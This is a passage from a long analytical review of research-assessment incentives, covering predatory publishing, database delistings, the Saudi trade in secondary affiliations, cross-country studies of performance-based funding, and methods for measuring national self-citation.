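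The number of South African articles in journals with strong evidence of being predatory rose from 6 in 2005 to 846 in 2014. Over the same period, the country's total output rose from 4,063 articles to 10,789, so suspected predatory journals published at most about a seventh of the increase.

The share of papers in suspected predatory journals varied widely between universities. It was 0.3 percent at the University of Cape Town and about 25 percent at Fort Hare and Walter Sisulu. Most of the papers with strong evidence of predatory publishing were in the social sciences, humanities and management. The government recognised three lists of journals, so universities broke no rule by claiming the subsidy for papers in suspected journals on those lists. Most of these journals came from the IBSS, a social science index that did not use citation measures to select its titles.

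Mouton and Valentine estimated that the government had paid between 100 and 300 million rand for such papers. The upper figure is roughly what the 2,891 papers with strong evidence of predatory publishing would have cost at the full rate. All 3,906 would have cost about 390 million, though papers co-written with authors elsewhere earned less.

It is unclear how many authors knew they were publishing in predatory journals. Mouton and Valentine think that many did not, and that senior colleagues sometimes gave young researchers bad advice. But *A Description of Predatory Publishing in South African Economics Departments* found that professors and associate professors wrote about half of the suspected papers in economics, and inexperience is not a convincing explanation for those papers.

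The higher education department later told universities that it would not subsidise papers in predatory journals. Stellenbosch University (2021) reports Mouton's finding that the number of these papers then fell. It also cites Andrew Kerr and Phillip de Jager, who argue that universities that avoid these journals lose out to those that produce many weak papers.

### Points in the Czech Republic and Poland

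The Czech Republic distributed institutional research money according to points awarded for each output, and the Polish ministry assigns points to journals on an official list. Both countries therefore rewarded volume, but Savina and Sterligov found only 1.64 percent of Czech papers and 0.65 percent of Polish papers in suspected predatory journals between 2011 and 2018. The Polish share was slightly below the American one.

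One likely reason is that both systems, like Norway's, gave more points for papers in journals of higher standing. Savina and Sterligov also left out the publisher Frontiers, although Beall had listed it. Any move towards the fast, fee-charging journals that Finland has since downgraded would mostly not show up in these figures.

### The study that a journal retracted

Macháček and Srholec made the broadest comparison. They matched the 1 April 2016 version of Beall's lists with a directory of periodicals and found 3,293 journals, 324 of which were covered by Scopus. Between 2015 and 2017, those 324 journals published 164,073 articles, or 2.8 percent of all articles in the database. They then calculated this share for each of 172 countries.

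Kazakhstan had the highest share of articles in predatory journals, at 17.0 percent, followed by Indonesia, Iraq, Albania and Malaysia. China's share was only 3.7 percent, but its authors contributed to about 44,000 of these articles, more than any other country's. Middle-income countries had the highest shares on average. Macháček and Srholec suggest that these countries invest in research before they have learned to evaluate it, and that the smallest research systems produce few enough papers for someone to check them. But iSchools' *Cross-Country Differences in Predatory Publishing* points out that they said they could "only speculate" about the role of evaluation rules, because they had no measure of the pressure to publish.

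*Scientometrics* published the study in February 2021. In May, Fred Fenter, the chief executive editor of Frontiers, demanded its immediate retraction, arguing mainly that Beall's lists were biased and unreliable. The journal's editor, Wolfgang Glänzel, asked for new reviews and retracted the paper in September. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers* (2021), the stated reasons were that the study lacked a control group, covered only four languages, and made unjustified generalisations about authors from some regions.

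The first two reasons are weak. The study examined how countries differed, so the other countries provided the comparison. A control group of reputable journals would help to show that the listed journals were worse, which is a separate question. The four languages were those spoken in the authors' countries, not those of the articles, and the study put countries with other languages in a separate group. The complaint about generalisations is stronger, since a national average is a poor guide to any particular author and Beall searched mainly for journals with websites in English.

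Frontiers also had a fair complaint about being on the list. Macháček and Srholec had said that it did not look like a typical predatory publisher, since 25 of its 29 journals in the study ranked in the top quarter of at least one field by citations. But leaving Frontiers out made their main result clearer, because the average share fell from 2.10 to 1.33 percent in high-income countries and only from 3.28 to 2.86 percent in lower-middle-income ones.

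Ismael Rafols, a member of the journal's editorial board, considered resigning and said that any errors warranted a correction at most. Predatory Publishing's *Books labelled published and retracted* reports that another journal, *Quantitative Science Studies*, accepted a largely unchanged version of the paper in August 2022. In a letter to *Scientometrics*, *Retraction of Predatory publishing in Scopus* (2023), several of the field's leading researchers rejected the retraction and criticised the pressure from Frontiers.

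### How the list changes the result

Beall published his criteria but often did not explain his decisions. Some criteria concerned missing peer review, while others concerned dead links and spelling mistakes, which are evidence of bad management but not of dishonesty. When he listed a publisher, he condemned all its journals, and 287 of the 324 journals in the study by Macháček and Srholec were included because their publisher was listed. The lists gave no dates, so a journal that had declined in 2015 looked as if it had always been bad.

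One test only partly supports the lists. In 2012 the journalist John Bohannon sent a seriously flawed fake paper to open-access journals. According to *The Perils of Predatory Journals and Conferences*, 82 percent of the publishers on Beall's list accepted it, but so did 45 percent of those in a respected directory of open-access journals.

The choice of journals has a large effect on the national figures. Savina and Sterligov included journals that Scopus had dropped and found titles that were missing from the directory Macháček and Srholec used:

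| Country | Macháček and Srholec, 2015–2017 | Savina and Sterligov, 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 17.0% | 36.0% | 41.6% | 18.7% |
| Indonesia | 16.7% | 32.9% | 35.0% | 30.4% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 19.1% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Malaysia | 11.6% | 17.3% | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| India | 9.7% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| South Korea | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 5.2% |

For Indonesia, one method gives about twice the share that the other does. But both methods ranked the six countries in the same order in 2016, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Estimates for small countries are even less certain. The 2017 report from IDEA at CERGE-EI put Albania's share at about a third, while Macháček and Srholec later put it at 12 percent.

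A yes-or-no label works poorly for journals of middling quality. *Unveiling the Predators* (2026), a review of detection methods, describes a proposal to rate journals as banks rate borrowers, on ten levels from AAA to D. This would be fairer to the journals, but a ministry would still have to choose the lowest level it would count, and authors would have a reason to look for the easiest journal to publish in that still counted.

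### When a database removes a journal

Kazakhstan provides the best evidence of what authors do when an index drops suspected predatory journals. Many apparently found replacements within two years. Scopus stopped indexing 35 such journals in 2014, including *Life Science Journal*. The share of Kazakhstan's papers published in suspected journals fell from 47 to 36 percent in 2015 but rose to 42 percent in 2016, when another suspected journal, the *International Journal of Environmental and Science Education*, published almost 9 percent of the country's papers.

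Scopus dropped another 140 suspected journals in 2016, and this time the share fell sharply. Savina and Sterligov warn that the fall may be misleading, because they saw authors switch quickly to new Scopus journals that could be just as dubious but were on no list. Beall deleted his lists in January 2017, so the later figures partly reflect how out of date the lists had become.

Indexes also tend to remove journals late. The *African Journal of Business Management* grew from 243 pages in 2007 to 13,579 in 2011. Mouton and Valentine report that Web of Science removed it in February 2012, about 18 months after receiving serious complaints. By then South African authors had published hundreds of papers there, and many had presumably used them to earn subsidies or promotion.

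Meho (2025), in *Gaming the Metrics?*, counted 978 journals that Scopus or Web of Science had removed for ethical or quality reasons between 2009 and June 2025. Of these, 209 were still in Scopus in 2023–2024 and published 125,465 articles in those two years, roughly 2 percent of all the articles Scopus indexed in that period. These figures will rise as Scopus removes more of the journals it indexed then.

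Retraction Watch's *Iraqi journal suspected of coercion, two others dropped from major citation databases* (2025) reports that Scopus dropped three Iraqi journals despite a government drive to raise the standing of the country's publications. One of them, the *Medical Journal of Babylon*, faced allegations that it had forced authors to cite its articles.

Journals also dispute the decisions. Scopus removed the home economics journal *Nurture* in June 2024 after indexing it for 12 years. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Biased’ and ‘unethical’* (2025), the journal called the decision biased against developing countries and said the reasons included an increase in articles, papers outside its subject and authors from more countries. Elsevier, which owns Scopus, added that the papers were weak and seldom cited. Rapid growth and a wider range of authors can be a sign of either a journal selling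 space or a successful one. Elsevier's role in judging other journals is also awkward because it is a large journal publisher.

### Buying the affiliation

A university can find it cheaper to raise its ranking by hiring a highly cited researcher than by producing papers. The Shanghai ranking counts each university's researchers on the Highly Cited Researchers list. Clarivate, the owner of Web of Science, compiles this list of about 7,000 scientists with several papers among the most cited 1 percent. SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions* estimates that one more listed researcher can lift a university by more than 100 places. Saudi Arabia's national plan, Vision 2030, aims for five universities in the world's top 200.

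*Science* reported in 2011 that Saudi universities were offering highly cited scientists contracts to list them as an additional affiliation. *Which of the world's institutions employ the most highly cited researchers?* (2014) ranked King Abdulaziz University second in the world, with 160 highly cited researchers. Dividing each researcher among their affiliations reduced the number to about 80. According to *A critical comparative analysis of five world university rankings* (2016), the historian of science Yves Gingras argued that printing secondary affiliations in the list of highly cited researchers had accidentally exposed a trade in them.

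The Shanghai ranking stopped counting secondary affiliations in 2014. The number of listed scientists giving a Saudi institution as their secondary affiliation fell from 129 in 2014 to 10 in 2020, while the number giving one as their primary affiliation rose from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022. Three-quarters of those 109 also named a foreign institution, compared with at most 13 percent in the other countries that SIRIS Academic examined. The rule change seems to have affected the order in which scientists listed their employers more than where they worked.

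In 2023 the newspaper *El País* reported that many of these scientists had received money to change their affiliation without changing jobs. The University of Córdoba in Spain suspended the chemist Rafael Luque for 13 years without pay for listing a Saudi university as his first affiliation while employed full-time in Córdoba. That November the Saudi total fell to 76, according to SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations*. Eleven of the Saudi names had a second affiliation in Spain in 2022, and none did in 2023. Clarivate had also tightened its screening, so it is unclear how many scientists withdrew and how many it excluded.

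The number of Saudi names on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers has kept falling. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) had 16 names on the 2025 list and said they made up 59 percent of the Saudi total, which implies about 27. Arab News' *KAUST tops Saudi universities with 16 researchers* (2026) reports that KAUST had 16 names on the November 2026 list, or 70 percent of the Saudi total, which implies about 23. That leaves about seven for all other Saudi institutions combined, whereas King Saud and King Abdulaziz universities had 44 between them in 2023. 王 and 宛 (2026) report in *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布* that Clarivate now screens for extreme output, excessive self-citation and other unusual patterns.

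Affiliations and co-authorship can also raise a university's count of papers. Meho looked for universities whose output rose sharply between 2018–2019 and 2023–2024 while their staff became much less likely to be first or corresponding author. Of the 18 that stood out, nine were Saudi and seven Indian. King Saud University's output rose from 8,492 papers to 27,186. Genuine collaboration also lowers the share of papers that a university leads, and Meho accepts that some of the growth may be legitimate. But rapid growth alone doesn't explain the decline in lead authorship, because 82 other fast-growing universities showed almost no such decline on average.

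### The case for targets

Requiring researchers to publish abroad can expose them to foreign referees and literature that they might otherwise ignore. It can also protect candidates without connections, which is partly why many Chinese researchers welcomed counts of international papers. Kazakh and Russian output also grew outside the suspected journals, which is consistent with some of this benefit.

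The protection disappears when the foreign journal sells acceptance, because a well-connected candidate can pay the fee as easily as anyone else. Honest candidates may be worse off than before, because they spend a year getting a paper into a demanding journal while their rivals publish in weeks.

Kazakhstan responded with stricter numerical thresholds and lists of approved journals. One threshold was a place in the top 25 percent by CiteScore, Scopus's measure of citations per paper, but some journals suspected of being predatory met it. A requirement that experts read the papers would be harder to evade. Kazakhstan had about 2,600 indexed papers in 2017, or 50 a week, so it could probably have had them all read. But it would have needed enough independent readers, and a shortage of them is one reason to rely on foreign journals.

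## Comparing countries: what performance-based funding does to output and quality

Data from a single country cannot show what would have happened there without reform, so several research teams have compared many countries, using those that did not reform to estimate how the others would have developed. Their results conflict. NIFU's *The effects of performance-based research funding systems*, a policy brief from a Norwegian research institute, ranks the effects of this funding among the most contested issues in science policy studies. Much of the dispute is about whether citations per paper rise or fall as the number of papers grows.

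### Rewards and submissions to *Science*

Most studies use data only on published papers. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, also obtained submission records from the journal *Science*, so they could measure how often researchers submitted papers as well as how often the journal accepted them. Researchers submitted 110,870 research articles between 2000 and 2009, and the journal accepted 7.3 percent of them. The analysis covered 30 countries, which supplied 95 percent of the submissions.

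Eleven of these countries introduced a lasting government incentive to publish during the decade. Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand and Norway linked university funding to research performance. China, South Korea and Turkey paid authors cash for articles in certain journals, while Germany and Spain linked performance to salary or promotion. Britain's system began before the period the data covers, so Britain counted as having no new incentive.

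The model was

$$\log S_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \beta H_{i,t-1} + \gamma R_{it}$$

Here $S_{it}$ is the expected number of submissions from country $i$ in year $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences between countries, $\tau_t$ captures changes common to all of them, and $H$ is the logarithm of accumulated spending on university research. $R$ is 0 before an incentive begins and 1 afterwards. The estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.198, and since $e^{0.198} = 1.22$, submissions were about 22 percent higher with an incentive than without one. The same conversion gives these figures for each type:

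| Incentive | Countries | Submissions | Published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 11 | +22% | +27% |
| University funding | 6 | +24% | +21% (not significant) |
| Cash bonuses | 3 | +46% | −2% (not significant) |
| Salary or promotion | 2 | +12% | +34% |

At face value, cash led researchers to submit more papers, while career rewards helped them get papers accepted. Suppose a country sends *Science* 100 papers a year and the journal accepts 7. If submissions rise by 46 percent and acceptances stay at 7, the success rate falls to 4.8 percent, and the editors have 46 more papers to reject.

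The contrast is less certain than it looks. The data behind the −2 percent estimate are compatible with anything from a 46 percent fall in published papers to a 78 percent rise. Franzoni and colleagues also estimated that cash lowered the acceptance rate by about a third, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for international collaboration and the countries represented on the journal's editorial board. The gain in published papers under career rewards remained significant with the same controls, though it shrank to 24 percent.

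The cash estimate also depends mostly on China, because South Korea's bonus began in 2006 and Turkey's in 2008, which left few years to observe. The Chinese bonuses were part of a ten-year government plan for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the rest of the plan could have raised submissions too. The Chinese bonuses could also reach half a salary or more, compared with about 7.5 percent of a salary in Turkey.

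*Science* published a nearly constant number of papers, about 800 a year, so one country's gain was usually another's loss. If two countries publish ten papers each and an incentive moves one paper from the second to the first, the first gains 10 percent, but comparing it with the second gives 22 percent (11/9). The estimates for published papers may therefore be too high. Because a thin paper has almost no chance of getting into *Science*, the study also can't show whether the same rewards led to more thin papers in weaker journals.

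### Thirty-one countries over two decades

*Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?* (Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2019) covers all the papers in Scopus from 31 countries between 1996 and 2016. Eighteen countries introduced some form of performance-based funding in those years, and the other 13 served as the comparison. All three researchers had posts at ANVUR, the Italian evaluation agency, which has an interest in the answer.

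Economic theory doesn't predict whether such funding should bring more papers or better ones. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo describe an academic whose pay is

$$w = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma n \bar{q}$$

where $x$ is hours of teaching, $n$ the number of papers and $\bar{q}$ the average standing of the journals. Raising $\gamma$ gives the academic a reason to do more research. But eight papers in journals with a weight of 1 pay exactly as much as two papers in journals with a weight of 4.

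In the data, the number of papers rose by 0.190 on a logarithmic scale, or about 21 percent, when the funding began. The gain then shrank each year:

$$\text{gain after } k \text{ years} = 0.190 - 0.012k$$

The study describes the effect as fading after a few years, but at this rate it would take about 16 years to disappear.

Whether there was any gain depends on how the model treats worldwide growth. The version above assumes that, without the reforms, the number of papers would have followed the same steady growth trend in every country. When the researchers let worldwide growth vary from year to year, the estimate fell to 0.135 (standard error 0.103), which is compatible with no effect. The second version is more realistic because Scopus does not add journals at a constant rate.

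The evidence on quality is also weak. The share of papers in the top tenth of journals did not change. Citation impact rose by about 5 percent of the world average, but only in one version of the model and only at the 10 percent significance level. Checchi and colleagues call this gain permanent because it did not shrink over time, but the initial gain was hard to distinguish from zero, so the lack of decline is poor evidence of a permanent effect.

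The results also differ on which kind of assessment helped. Across all fields, after allowing for research spending and staff, peer review seemed to drive the rise in citations. Within individual fields, count-based assessment seemed to work better, with gains in agriculture, medicine and the social sciences, while peer review had a clear effect only in the social sciences. The measure of citation impact includes citations from a country's own researchers, which *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) examines separately.

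Checchi also worked on a newer study of 31 countries over the same years, *How to Pay for Scientific Research* (Checchi, De Fraja and colleagues, 2024). It found that performance-based funding modestly raised the quantity and prestige of publications but had no effect on their influence, a measure of long-term scientific impact. In the earlier study, by contrast, the share of papers in top journals stayed flat while citations seemed to rise. The studies' different definitions of quality may explain the conflict, but a finding that changes this easily is a poor basis for policy.

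The newer study did find a rise in influence where universities had more control over hiring and promotion. Choosing whom to hire gives a university a way to improve its research in response to a national incentive, when it might otherwise only be able to ask its existing staff for more.

### Spending, evaluation and highly cited papers

Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, asked how many more highly cited papers a country gained for each increase in spending. They compared changes because countries' spending levels are hard to compare. For example, some countries treat doctoral candidates as students and others treat them as paid staff.

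*Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, the two researchers' own summary in ScienceNordic, covers 17 countries and measures output by the number of papers among the most cited 10 percent. Differences in total funding accounted for nearly 70 percent of the variation in this output. The researchers conclude that more spending produces better science, but they measured the number of highly cited papers rather than their share of all papers. If a country doubled its spending and published twice as many papers, with a tenth of them still highly cited, it would double its highly cited output without improving its average paper.

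That left about 30 percent for everything else, including the design of the funding system. Tying core funding to performance did not explain the differences. But countries that regularly evaluated past research were considerably more efficient, and some of them attached no money to the results. This fits Hicks's argument that prestige matters more than money. Countries that relied heavily on competitive project grants, such as the United Kingdom and Finland, gained less from extra spending than the Netherlands and Spain, which gave universities more of their money directly.

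University autonomy was also associated with lower efficiency, with a correlation of about −0.58. If that figure is based on all 17 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.83 and −0.14. Sandström and Van den Besselaar suggest that autonomous universities give managers more power and researchers less freedom, but they had little data on academic freedom and called their conclusions provisional.

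This could be consistent with the 2024 finding that control over hiring helps, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 study measured what happened after governments introduced performance-based funding, and the other measured the return on extra spending under any system. Autonomy could strengthen a country's response to a new incentive even if that country still gets less than others from each additional euro.

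### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree about which countries have performance-based funding and when they adopted it. RoRI's *About AGORRA*, a project page from the Research on Research Institute, notes that some national systems allocate money while others only give advice, and that some assess individuals while others assess whole universities. Two of the studies above classified the same countries in these ways:

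| Country | Franzoni and colleagues | Checchi and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | University funding, 2006 | Peer review, 2002 |
| Belgium | University funding, 2006 | Formula, 2003 |
| Germany | Salary and promotion, 2004 | Limited system, no date |
| Italy | University funding, 2009 | Peer review, 2011 |
| Norway | University funding, 2006 | Formula, 2003 |
| Spain | Salary and promotion, 2001 | None |

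The Australian government began paying for publications in 1995, which matches neither date given for the country. The 2019 study therefore treats Australia as unreformed in years when these payments had already begun, and then as a peer-review country while they continued. It also puts Italy in the peer-review group, although ANVUR graded articles largely by algorithm. Only six countries adopted what the study calls peer review during the period it covers, so these two doubtful cases could easily produce its surprising result that peer review raised output more than formulas did. The study took its categories mainly from Jonkers's *Research Performance Based Funding Systems*. The data on *Science* have a similar problem with China, dating its bonuses to 2001, about a decade after Nanjing University began paying them.

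The amount of money at stake is just as hard to establish. Checchi and colleagues cite performance-based shares of funding of 27 percent in the United Kingdom, 23 percent in Finland, 17 percent in Italy, 7 percent in Norway, 3 percent in Sweden and 1 percent in Austria. But Hicks put the Italian share at 2 percent, and Sīle and Vanderstraeten reported that performance determined 20 percent of Swedish state research funding by 2014. The figures probably refer to different years and different totals. In *Performance-based research funding in EU Member States*, Zacharewicz, Lepori and colleagues (2019) found such large differences in money and method that they left a full comparison of the sums to later work. The 2019 study by Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo recorded only whether a country had a system, so it treated systems that allocated a small share of funding the same as those that allocated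 a large one.

That study also could not separate the effect of assessment from the effect of tying funding to it, because too few countries had introduced one without the other. However, Technopolis' *International Landscape Study of Research and Innovation Systems* (2019), a survey of 20 countries, describes some assessments that provide strategic information without affecting funding.

Expanding database coverage can also make research output appear to grow. In the 2019 study, the underlying trend in indexed papers was about 18 percent a year in the humanities and 7 percent in the natural sciences. Humanities scholars surely did not increase their research that fast for two decades. Scopus was adding their journals, and some scholars were moving from books and local journals to indexed ones. The estimated effect of peer-review systems was also much larger in the humanities (35 percent)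 and social sciences (38 percent) than in the natural sciences (13 percent). Some of this gain may therefore come from research that would previously have gone unindexed, as happened with education research in Gothenburg.

Finally, governments often reform funding while changing other things. A comparison of Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden for DFiR, Denmark's advisory council on research policy, links Danish academic success to changes in research funding, including a new national research foundation, and to a greater emphasis on doctoral education. Researchers who looked only at the date of one funding formula would credit that formula with the effects of the other changes.

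Thelwall and Levitt, in *National scientific performance evolution patterns*, add that most of the likely causes of national growth, such as increased funding, should also raise average citation impact. The number of papers and the citations per paper would then rise together in a growing country under almost any funding rule, so a rise in citations is weak evidence that a formula worked. A fall in citations during rapid growth, as Butler described in Australia, would be more surprising than the rise her critics found.

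### Who receives the reward, and how automatically

Critics often suspect that the worst incentives pay individuals automatically, with nobody reading the work. There is a good theoretical reason for this, since a personal bonus rewards the author more than a payment shared with colleagues. If a department of 20 earns $1,000 for a paper and shares it equally, the author gets $50, while a personal bonus pays the full $1,000. Checchi and colleagues discuss this as a free-rider problem, but add that departments can shame colleagues who do not contribute.

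The national cases offer a rough test:

| Rule | Who gets the reward | How it follows from the work | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese bonuses | Author | Automatic | 3.7% of papers in suspected predatory journals, 2015–2017 |
| Kazakh doctoral rule | Student | Automatic minimum | 17.0% of papers in suspected predatory journals, 2015–2017 |
| Italian habilitation | Candidate | Automatic thresholds, then a committee | Self-citation up 9.5% |
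| South African subsidy | University | Automatic | 3.4% of subsidised papers in suspected predatory journals, 2005–2014 |
| Australian formula | University | Automatic | Universities' share of papers in the least cited journals doubled |
| Norwegian points | University | Automatic, with weights for journals | No visible move to the weakest journals |
| British assessment | University | Expert panels | 4% more papers before deadlines, with 5% fewer citations |

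These responses are in different units, so nobody can rank the seven rules by harm, but some comparisons are still useful. China and Kazakhstan both rewarded individuals automatically, and Macháček and Srholec measured both countries with the same list of journals. China's share of papers in suspected journals was only slightly above the worldwide 2.8 percent, while Kazakhstan's was about six times as high. By then most Chinese bonus policies paid more for better journals, but a Kazakh student could meet the minimum with a paper in any indexed journal. The countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the standard for the reward matters as much as who receives it.

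The quality standard for rewarding papers seems to matter for universities too. South Africa and Australia paid universities the same for weak papers as for strong ones, while Norway gave more points for papers in selective journals. Of the three, only Norway avoided a visible shift towards weak outlets.

The *Science* data also support this. Career rewards in Germany and Spain were as personal as the cash bonuses, but they were associated with more published papers as well as more submissions. They were also less automatic, since German universities negotiated salaries and a Spanish agency evaluated researchers before promotion. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only two countries with career rewards and three with cash bonuses.

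Even an automatic bonus based on the journal's standing is a crude reward for quality. Vîiu (2021) examined articles rewarded with money according to journal metrics and found that some with markedly different citation impact had earned identical amounts. Such bonuses can fail to track quality even when nobody is gaming them.

The official recipient of the funding is also a poor guide to who feels the incentive. A comparison based only on national rules would class Sweden's incentive as institutional, but Hammarfelt and colleagues found universities there that rewarded authors for each article.

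The evidence supports only part of the critics' view. Automatic rewards seem to cause problems when a low-effort paper earns as much as a good one, whether the money goes to an author or a university. Personal rewards probably produce a stronger response than institutional ones, but no study has compared the two under the same rule. The German and Spanish results suggest that personal rewards can also strengthen the response governments want.

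### The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment

Many research organisations now want to rely less on counts. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, a voluntary alliance formed in 2022, asks its members to judge research mainly through qualitative peer review and to abandon inappropriate uses of the journal impact factor and the h-index. Its members include universities, funders and national agencies, so it could affect both national rules and the local rules applied to individual researchers.

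RoRI's *Next-generation research assessment* lists national reforms under way in 2025 in Australia, Italy, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic, and reports that many experts thought change was too slow. In *Transforming Assessment*, Rushforth, Trinh and colleagues (2025) surveyed research funders about their approaches, and CLACSO's *How are national systems for evaluating publicly funded research evolving?* reports that fifty bodies took part. A survey of funders can show which rules they have adopted, but not whether researchers have stopped splitting papers or citing themselves to raise a score.

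The country comparisons can't show this either, because their data end years before the coalition began. Its effects will be hard to isolate even with newer data, because organisations join voluntarily and those already giving up counts have the most reason to sign. The British experience also suggests that peer review changes the form of gaming without ending it.

Norway may provide a cleaner test of what happens when publications stop earning money, because publication points still bring funding to its hospitals and research institutes but no longer to its universities. If the money drove output, university publishing should now slow relative to publishing in those institutions. If it doesn't, either the payments had little effect or universities still count publications out of habit, and researchers would need to study individual departments to find out which.

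## Telling gaming from other causes in national data

The studies of performance-based funding began with a list of policies and looked for their effects. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, instead looked for countries with unusual citation trends, then asked what policies those countries had adopted. This approach can reveal gaming that nobody suspected, but it also makes it easy to blame a policy that had nothing to do with the trend.

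### Two ways to count a country's self-citations

The two researchers used Scopus data on the 50 countries with at least 100,000 publications between 1996 and 2019. For each country and year, they calculated the share of citations that were country self-citations under two definitions. Under the broad definition, which the inwardness measure also uses, a citation counts if the citing and cited papers share any country. Under the narrow definition, it counts only if an author of the cited paper who works in the country also wrote the citing paper.

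They illustrate the difference with a small invented network. Paper 1 has Dutch and Italian authors, papers 2 and 3 are Italian, and five later papers cite them:

| Citing paper | Papers cited | Italy, broad | Italy, narrow | Netherlands, broad | Netherlands, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, no Dutch or Italian author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, by a Dutch author of paper 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
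| 6, by Italian authors of the cited papers | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7, by other Italians | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, by Italian authors of the cited papers | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Of Italy's 8 citations, 88 percent are self-citations on the broad count and 63 percent on the narrow one. For the Netherlands, which has 5 citations, the shares are 80 and 20 percent. Three of the four broad Dutch self-citations come from Italian papers, so the Netherlands appears inward-looking only because its Italian partners cited the joint work.

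The narrow count removes that distortion but misses paper 7. Neither count can show whether paper 7's authors belong to a citation club or simply found paper 1 useful.

Between 1996 and 2018, China's broad share rose by 24 percentage points, while its narrow share fell by 22. Baccini and Petrovich interpret the widening gap as a sign that foreign partners increasingly cite joint papers with Chinese authors. But citations between Chinese researchers who have never written a paper together also widen the gap, and China had far more such researchers by 2018.

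### Correcting for size

The broad share also tends to be higher in large countries. It averaged 56 percent in the United States and 25 percent in the Netherlands, although the narrow shares were nearly equal, at 22 and 20 percent. Several formulas try to correct for size. If $s$ is a country's self-citation share and $\alpha$ its share of the world's papers, three of them are

$$\frac{s}{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \frac{s/(1-s)}{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} \qquad\qquad s \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

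The first, the over-citation ratio, has a maximum that falls as a country's share of the world's papers rises. A country with a third of those papers cannot score above 3, while one with 3.3 percent can reach 30. The second, an odds ratio, becomes infinite if a country cites only itself. The third avoids both problems but is harder to interpret.

All three measures can mislead when researchers use them to follow a country over time. Suppose a country's self-citation share stays at 20 percent while its share of world papers falls from 4 to 3 percent because China is publishing more. The over-citation ratio rises from 5.0 to 6.7, the odds ratio from 6.0 to 8.1 and the third measure from 0.64 to 0.70, although nobody in the country has changed how they cite.

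Baccini and Petrovich therefore kept the plain share and compared only the shapes of the trends. They measured the distance between two countries' time series, $X$ and $Y$, by

$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{2\,(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The distance is 0 for two trends of the same shape, about 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. They then drew a map on which countries with similar trends lay close together and looked for those far from the main cluster.

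This removes differences in size but also ignores how much a country changed. A steady fall from 30 to 29 percent has the same shape as a steady fall from 30 to 15 percent, so the distance between them is 0. A country can therefore stand out because its trend changed direction, even if the change was small.

### How the citation window hides a spike

The researchers also had to choose a citation window, the period after publication in which citations count. A fixed window makes the years comparable, but a long one can hide a sudden change.

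In their example, a country's papers receive 100 citations a year. A new policy raises self-citations to 80 in the first year, and they return to 40 in each of the next two years after the government drops it. The share for the first year is

$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.80 \qquad\qquad \frac{80+40}{200} = 0.60 \qquad\qquad \frac{80+40+40}{300} = 0.53$$

with windows of one, two and three years. The normal level is 0.40, so a three-year window hides two-thirds of the spike.

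Baccini and Petrovich chose a two-year window, covering the year of publication and the next. This catches authors who cite their own newest papers but misses those who cite their own older papers to raise their h-index, which Italian candidates also had a reason to do.

### Why one study found a rise and the other a fall

In 2019, Baccini and colleagues found that the broad self-citation share rose in all eleven G10 countries between 2000 and 2016. The 2023 study found that both shares fell in most countries. Baccini and Petrovich attribute the conflict to the earlier study's citation window, which they say ran from each paper's publication to 2016. Papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect citations, while papers from 2016 had one. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, so they make up more of the total when the window is short.

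A simple calculation can test whether this is enough to explain the rise. Suppose that each year's papers receive 100 citations a year, of which 30 are country self-citations in the first two years and 25 in every later year. Nobody's behaviour changes, yet the earlier method gives these results:

| Year of publication | Years counted | Self-citation share |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 17 | 435/1,700 = 25.6% |
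| 2008 | 9 | 235/900 = 26.1% |
| 2016 | 1 | 30/100 = 30.0% |

The share rises by 0.5 points in the first eight years and 3.9 in the next eight, while the real average for the eleven countries rose by 1.24 points and then 3.98. The shrinking window can thus produce both the rise and its acceleration. Baccini and Petrovich got similar results with fixed windows of one, two and five years, which suggests that the changing window length caused the conflict. Running the old calculation on the new data would show how much of the rise the changing window explains.

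The shrinking window can't fully explain Italy's larger rise, because with a fixed window Italy still moved away from the others after 2010 and ended with the highest narrow share in the group. But the shrinking window may have exaggerated the Italian gap in the earlier study. If Italian authors mostly added citations to their recent papers, as that study argued, those citations would count most in the years with the shortest windows.

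The general fall in the domestic share of citations is harder to explain. Baccini and Petrovich point out that the number of papers worldwide grows by about 4 percent a year and the number of references per paper by 1.8 percent, so total references double every 12 years. But the domestic share falls only if citations from abroad grow faster than domestic ones, and worldwide growth alone does not explain why they would.

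### Twelve unusual countries

Twelve countries stood out on both counts. In Indonesia, Russia and Ukraine the shares even turned from falling to rising. Baccini and Petrovich then reviewed each country's research policies and found rewards for papers or citations in all twelve:

| Country | Policies they point to |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Payments from 2002 based on papers, citations and impact factors |
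| Colombia | Salary points for publications from 2002, with citations measured from 2009 |
| Saudi Arabia | Salary rises and promotions tied to papers and citations, after national plans of the mid-2000s |
| Malaysia | A 2007 plan to increase the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations |
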